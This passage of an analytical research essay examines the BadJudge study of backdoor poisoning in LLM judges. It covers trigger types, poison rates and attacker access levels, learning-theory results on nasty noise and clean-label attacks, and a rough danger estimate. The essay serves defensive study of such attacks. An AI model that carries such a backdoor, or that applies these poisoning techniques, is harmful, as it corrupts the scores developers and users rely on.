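For the five-point judge, whose training scores were evenly spread, $t = 0.2$ and the factor is only 1.25. For a pairwise judge, if the attacker puts the trigger into a randomly chosen answer in each pair, $t$ is about 0.5 and the factor is 2. For a guardrail trained on data that are 90% safe, the factor is 10 if the attacker wants unsafe text marked safe.

This count doesn't explain the BadJudge results. The rare-word attacks on the five-point judge, trained on 100,000 examples, compare as follows:

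| Access and poison rate | False labels | Triggered examples that already had a five | Share of fives after poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal, 10% | 0 | 2,000 to 10,000 | 1.25% |
| Partial, 10% | About 8,000 | About 2,000 | 25.0% |
| Full, 1% | 1,000 | 0 | 76.3% |
| Full, 10% | 10,000 | 0 | 93.8% |

The partial-access attack used about eight times as many false labels as the 1% attack but achieved a third of its success rate. The 2,000 honest fives also contained the trigger, but they can't have lowered the success rate by contradicting it, because every triggered example in the training set had the top score under both partial and full access.

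The judge also had enough opportunity to learn the trigger. Tong and colleagues trained it on each example once, in batches of 16. Under partial access, an average batch contained 1.3 falsely labelled triggered examples, whereas in the 1% attack only about one batch in six contained any.

Some of the gap may exist because the candidate in the 1% test apparently wrote better answers, which are probably easier to raise to a five. GPT-4o-mini gave the candidate's answers an average score of 2.48 in the 1% test and 1.64 in the partial-access test. The unpoisoned judge also rated the answers in the 1% test higher, at 2.03 compared with 1.35.

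That difference disappears when both attacks use a 10% poison rate. GPT-4o-mini's averages were 1.64 for partial access and 1.61 for full access, yet the success rate still rose from 25.0% to 93.8%. The full-access attack had only 25% more false labels. There might be a threshold between 8,000 and 10,000 false labels, but the success of the 1% attack makes that hard to believe.

Random variation between training runs could better explain the gap. The choice of 80 test questions can't account for a difference between 20 scores of five and 75. Tong and colleagues say the 25.0% is an average over three seeds, which should reduce this variation somewhat, but they don't report how much the runs differed, and the pattern of success rates looks more like that of single runs. Other partial-access results suggest that this one was unusually low. The style trigger reached 85.0% with the same number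 of false labels, and when the rare word was meant to lower a competitor's score, partial and full access both reached 96.2%.

A difference in the code could also be responsible. The published pseudocode has only one version of the attack, which gives every altered example the top score, so it doesn't show how the three levels differed. The expression that selects the examples to poison, if read as Python, would skip the first 10% of the dataset and alter the rest. This is probably an error in the write-up, since poisoning 90% of the data is unlikely to have produced the weak partial-access result.

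A fairly small experiment could separate these explanations. One set of judges would train on 10,000 randomly chosen triggered examples, about 8,000 of them with false labels. A second set would train on those 8,000 without the honest fives, and a third on 10,000 examples with false labels. Comparing the first two sets would show whether the honest fives interfere, and comparing the last two would show what the extra false labels contribute. Five runs of each, at about five hours a run, would take around 75 hours on the team's four graphics cards. Tong and colleagues have released their code, which others could adapt.

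Until someone does this, there is much stronger evidence that label access matters than that the choice of subset does. Going from no false labels to thousands changes what the judge can learn. Choosing which examples to relabel changed that number by only a quarter in this dataset, far too little to explain the measured jump.

### What choosing the examples is worth in theory

Learning theorists have studied similar attackers for decades, using exact definitions of noise. In malicious noise, the attacker controls each training example independently with probability $\eta$ and can replace it with any input and any label. In nasty noise, the attacker sees all $n$ clean examples before choosing which to replace, and the number replaced still averages $\eta n$. Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz introduced this stronger attacker in *PAC Learning with Nasty Noise*.

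Malicious noise resembles partial access, because the attacker controls inputs and labels but not which examples are altered. Nasty noise resembles full access. The match isn't exact, since an annotator usually controls a roughly fixed number of examples rather than having a random chance to alter each one. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes poisoning from noise by two features, a fixed budget and the freedom to pick targets. By that definition, the partial-access annotator is between the two, with a roughly fixed budget but no choice of targets.

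Suppose a learner must decide between two rules for labelling text, one true and one false, that disagree on 11.1% of inputs. With 1,000 examples and $\eta = 0.10$, the malicious attacker controls about 100 random examples, leaving 900 clean ones. About 100 of the clean examples support the true rule over the false one, and the attacker makes all 100 corrupted examples support the false rule. The evidence is now tied, and the data would look the same if the true and false rules were swapped. A learner that always makes the same choice from the same data will therefore be wrong in one of the two situations, with an error of 11.1%.

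The nasty attacker can create a tie between rules that disagree on 20% of inputs. The rules differ on 200 examples, and the attacker reverses the labels of 100 of them, so each rule matches 100 of the 200 labels. The nasty attacker does more damage because each change removes a piece of true evidence and adds a false one.

If the set of possible rules isn't trivial, a learner that doesn't randomise its predictions can't guarantee an error below $\eta/(1-\eta)$ under malicious noise or $2\eta$ under nasty noise.

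| Noise rate | Best guaranteed error, malicious | Best guaranteed error, nasty | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\eta = 0.10$ | 11.1% | 20% | 1.80 |
| $\eta = 0.01$ | 1.01% | 2% | 1.98 |

Choosing the examples therefore nearly doubles the worst-case error. Both figures assume unlimited computing time. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* what happens when the learner must run in a reasonable time, and found two very different answers.

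If the learning algorithm has to work for every possible distribution of inputs, the two kinds of noise are essentially equivalent. Any efficient algorithm that achieves error $\varepsilon$ under malicious noise can be turned into one that achieves at most

$$1.01\big(\varepsilon(1-\eta) + \eta\big)$$

under nasty noise at the same rate. With $\varepsilon = 0.111$ and $\eta = 0.10$, this is about 0.202, almost exactly the 20% in the table. Being short of computing time doesn't widen the gap. The intuition is that when the attacker removes clean examples, the remaining data look like an honest sample from some other distribution, and the algorithm already has to cope with that one too.

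If the algorithm only has to work for one fixed distribution, the gap between malicious and nasty noise can be arbitrarily large. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Under that assumption, there is a task that an efficient algorithm can learn despite malicious noise at some rate $\eta$, but on which no efficient algorithm can reach even 51% accuracy under nasty noise at a hundredth of that rate. The same holds for any other fraction, with a different task for each.

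In the construction, the labels of many examples encode a secret code, with each bit repeated many times. An attacker who controls a random set of examples can add copies with the wrong bit, but some correct copies survive. The learner detects the conflict, treats the bit as missing and recovers the code from the other bits. An attacker who chooses which examples to control can replace every correct copy of a bit, so the learner cannot detect the change. Because the code contains few ones, this attacker can turn them all into zeros by changing a small share of the examples, which leaves the learner with no information about the code.

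This task is artificial, and Blanc and colleagues also describe a broad class of algorithms for which the gap is at most a factor of two in the noise rate. These algorithms ignore contradictory examples, so adding the same input twice with opposite labels doesn't change their output. A language-model judge doesn't quite fit this class, because training on such a pair makes it less certain about that input.

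An attacker who can choose which training examples to poison can remove evidence that would teach the judge to ignore the trigger. This matters little for a meaningless two-letter trigger, because the clean data contain almost no such evidence. It should matter more for a trigger that occurs naturally, such as a writing style or a company's name. An attacker could look for clean answers with the trigger that got low scores and raise those scores. In the full-access experiment, Tong and colleagues chose examples only by their original scores, so they didn't test the advantage that the theory identifies.

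### Overall error and backdoor success are different things

These limits also fail to capture a backdoor's severity, because they describe a model's error on ordinary inputs, while the attack success rate is measured on inputs that contain the trigger. Suppose one in every 1,000 answers a judge reads contains a trigger, and the judge gets 90% of those wrong. The backdoor adds only 0.09 percentage points to the judge's overall error, well within a 2% limit, but answers with the trigger still get the verdict the attacker wants almost every time.

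Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, defined success for a backdoor directly. Their attacker takes random examples that don't belong to the target class, adds a trigger that doesn't affect the correct label, and gives them the target label. The attack works if the trained classifier then assigns the target label to nearly all triggered inputs from outside that class. With enough clean data, the classifier can also be accurate on ordinary inputs. In the cases they analysed, a successful attack needs a number of poisoned examples on the order of

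$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}\left(d + \log\frac{1}{\delta}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor may fail, $\delta$ is the chance that the whole attack fails, and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the set of possible classifiers is. The size of the clean dataset doesn't appear in the formula. A developer who collects ten times as much clean data reduces the poison rate by a factor of ten without making the attack need any more examples. Souly and colleagues later found a similar pattern in language-model pretraining.

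Every poisoned example in this theory has a false label, so the theory describes an attacker much like the one in the full-access experiment. The formula gives a sufficient number of false labels, and the guarantee still holds with more, so the theory gives no reason to expect 8,000 to work worse than 1,000. But the guarantee is for classifiers that fit their training data perfectly, and nobody has shown that it holds for a large language model trained once on each example.

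An attack also depends on the model's spare capacity. A model is vulnerable if it can memorise arbitrary labels for inputs that never occur in normal use while keeping its behaviour on normal inputs. Suppose a classifier measures 1,000 features of a text, but ordinary text varies in only 50 of them. An attacker can use one of the other 950 as a trigger without changing how the classifier treats ordinary text. Manoj and Blum showed that if there are enough spare dimensions and the two classes are clearly separated, even a random change to the input makes a good trigger, so the attacker doesn't need to know what ordinary data look like. They also proved that some simple kinds of classifier lack the capacity for a successful backdoor. The model's spare capacity can therefore matter as much as the attacker's access.

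### Correct labels can still cause chosen mistakes

Blum, Hanneke and colleagues (2021) proved in *Robust learning under clean-label attack* that correctly labelled examples can badly harm a model's performance on one chosen input while leaving its overall error low. The near-zero success of the minimal attack therefore does not show that such examples are harmless.

Suppose a classifier labels points on a line from 0 to 1 as positive or negative, and every point is actually negative. The classifier is trained on 99 random points, all correctly labelled, which divide the line into 100 gaps. It predicts positive inside the widest gap and negative everywhere else. This fits all the training data, and the error is only the width of that gap, typically about 5% of the line.

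To cause a mistake at one particular point, an attacker adds correctly labelled points to the other gaps until the gap around the target is the widest. The classifier then gets the target wrong, although every label is true and the overall error is no higher than before. The attacker could do this for any point outside the training set, so the attackable rate, the share of inputs that some clean-label attacker could make the classifier get wrong, is 100%. A more cautious rule, which predicts positive only where the training data require it, gets no points wrong here, whatever correctly labelled points the attacker adds.

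Linear classifiers separate the classes with a flat boundary. If examples can lie arbitrarily close to that boundary and there are at least two features, no amount of training data guarantees them a low attackable rate. If there is a gap between the classes, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed can grow exponentially with the number of features. Support vector machines, a standard method that places the boundary as far as possible from both classes, can need exponentially many examples even when the attacker adds just one example.

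A learner does better when the attacker can add at most $t$ examples, because it can then keep the attackable rate low with an amount of data roughly proportional to $t$. A developer who doubles the clean data could therefore tolerate about twice as many poisoned examples. More clean data helps here, unlike in the backdoor result, because the attacker can't give any example a false label.

Most of these attackers can barely change the overall error. If a learner picks a rule that fits all its data, the true rule still fits after correctly labelled examples are added, so the usual guarantees hold. *Learning with Monotone Adversarial Corruptions* (Larsen, Pabbaraju and Shetty, 2026) showed that more sophisticated learners can lose their guarantees. One method with nearly the best possible accuracy on clean data reached an error of 25% after an attacker who had seen the data added an equal number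 of correctly labelled examples. The method kept its guarantee when the attacker had to choose the additions without seeing the data.

Input access can be powerful for an attacker who knows a lot. The attacker that Blum and colleagues assume knows the entire training set, the true rule and the input to attack. That assumption is fairly realistic for some judges, because some train on public datasets, benchmark questions are often public, and the owner of a candidate can work out in advance which of its answers a judge will see. A website owner hoping to influence a future base model knows far less.

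Even a well-informed attacker of this kind would have to prepare a separate attack for each answer, while a trigger works on every answer that contains it. The theorems also concern yes-or-no classifiers, usually with simple rules. They show that an attack with minimal access can be strong in principle, but a developer can't use them to estimate how much a real judge's scores would change.

### How often success rose with access

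The average success rate rose at both steps in the experiment with the attacker's own scores. To test the premise properly, it helps to look at every task and trigger separately and to subtract the success rate before poisoning. These are the gains in percentage points:

| Task | Trigger | Minimal | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise own score | Rare word | +1.3 | +25.0 | +93.8 |
| Raise own score | Style | 0 | +71.2 | +57.5 |
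| Raise own score | Syntax | 0 | +10.0 | +82.5 |
| Lower a competitor's score | Rare word | −23.8 | +32.5 | +27.5 |
| Lower a competitor's score | Style | +20.0 | +18.8 | +15.0 |
| Lower a competitor's score | Syntax | +22.5 | +31.2 | +31.2 |
| Win a comparison | Rare word | +12.5 | −2.5 | +72.5 |
| Win a comparison | Style | −18.8 | −16.2 | −11.2 |
| Win a comparison | Syntax | −13.8 | −12.5 | −15.0 |

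The gain rose with each added level of access in only three of the nine rows, and in one of those the attack left the attacker worse off at every level. Adding label access to input access increased the gain in seven of the nine rows. Adding subset choice increased it in four, reduced it in four and made no difference in one.

Tong and colleagues write that access "highly correlates with attack severity". If the levels are numbered 1, 2 and 3, the correlation between level and gain is about 0.88 for the attacker's own scores, which supports the claim. Across all 27 attacks in the table, it is about 0.50. More access still tends to help, but a developer couldn't use the access level to predict how a particular attack would turn out.

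The table slightly understates the effect of the competitor attacks because their starting rates were high, and happened to be higher at the higher levels of access, which left less room for a gain. With the style trigger, the attack converted 53% of the remaining answers under minimal access, 79% under partial and 80% under full. By this measure, the effect rose from minimal to partial access and then barely changed, despite the apparent decline in the table. These figures still give no evidence that subset choice helped.

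Severity also depends on which metric matters to the attacker. The minimal rare-word attack had a negligible success rate but raised the candidate's average score by about one point out of five. That could be enough to overtake a rival on a leaderboard, which takes a higher average rather than a perfect score.

### From severity to danger

The step from severity to danger is the weakest of the four. Tong and colleagues describe insider sabotage and hacking as both impractical and the most severe cases. These descriptions are compatible because severity measures the damage if an attack works. A danger ranking must also include how likely someone is to try the attack, whether the poison gets into the model, whether anyone notices, and how many judges it affects.

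Attackers are more likely to attempt an attack that takes little money and time. Expired domains are cheap, while an annotator has to get hired and work through the assigned examples. Making a poisoned judge takes only a few hours of computing, but persuading a developer to use it could take far longer. The number of models affected also matters. Poisoned text in the training data of a widely used base model could affect every judge built on it, while an annotator at one company may affect only that company's judge.

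A strong attack can also be easy to notice. The style trigger under partial access cut clean accuracy by almost 19 points. A developer who knew what accuracy to expect would need to check about 50 ordinary answers to have an 80% chance of noticing a drop that large, using the usual 5% threshold for false alarms. The rare word under full access did not lower clean accuracy, so this test would miss it no matter how many answers the developer checked.

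These factors can be combined in a rough estimate of the expected damage,

$$D = p_{\text{try}} \times p_{\text{enter}} \times p_{\text{unnoticed}} \times n \times s,$$

where $p_{\text{try}}$ is the chance that someone makes the attempt this year, $p_{\text{enter}}$ is the chance that the poison gets into a judge, $p_{\text{unnoticed}}$ is the chance that nobody catches it, $n$ is the number of judges affected, and $s$ is the severity. In the example below, the severities are the average gains from the experiment with the attacker's own scores. **All the probabilities and numbers of judges are invented.**

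| | Website owner | Annotator | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | 20% | 5% | 2% |
| The poison gets in | 10% | 50% | 20% |
| Nobody notices | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Judges affected | 50 | 1 | 3 |
| Severity, in percentage points | 0.4 | 35.4 | 77.9 |
| Expected damage | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

With these numbers, the annotator is a greater danger than the model supplier, even though the supplier's attack is more than twice as severe. The website owner is the least dangerous, but not by much, despite an attack almost 200 times less severe than the supplier's. Different guesses could easily change this order.

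The website owner's position is especially uncertain. Their expected damage would exceed the annotator's if the severity were 0.6 percentage points instead of 0.4. The BadJudge experiment can't reliably distinguish between those values, because a single test answer changes its result by 1.25 points. It also tested poisoned fine-tuning data, whereas the website owner's text would normally enter through pretraining. The expected damage would be 4.5, more than eight times the annotator's, if poisoning through pretraining added 5 points to the share of fives, but it would be zero if later training on clean scores completely removed the effect.

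Attackers can also change routes. Someone who starts with a website can apply for annotation work or upload a model under another name. If a developer checks only downloaded models because weight poisoning is the most severe attack, the other routes may become more attractive. The developer's ranking would then change the probabilities in the table.
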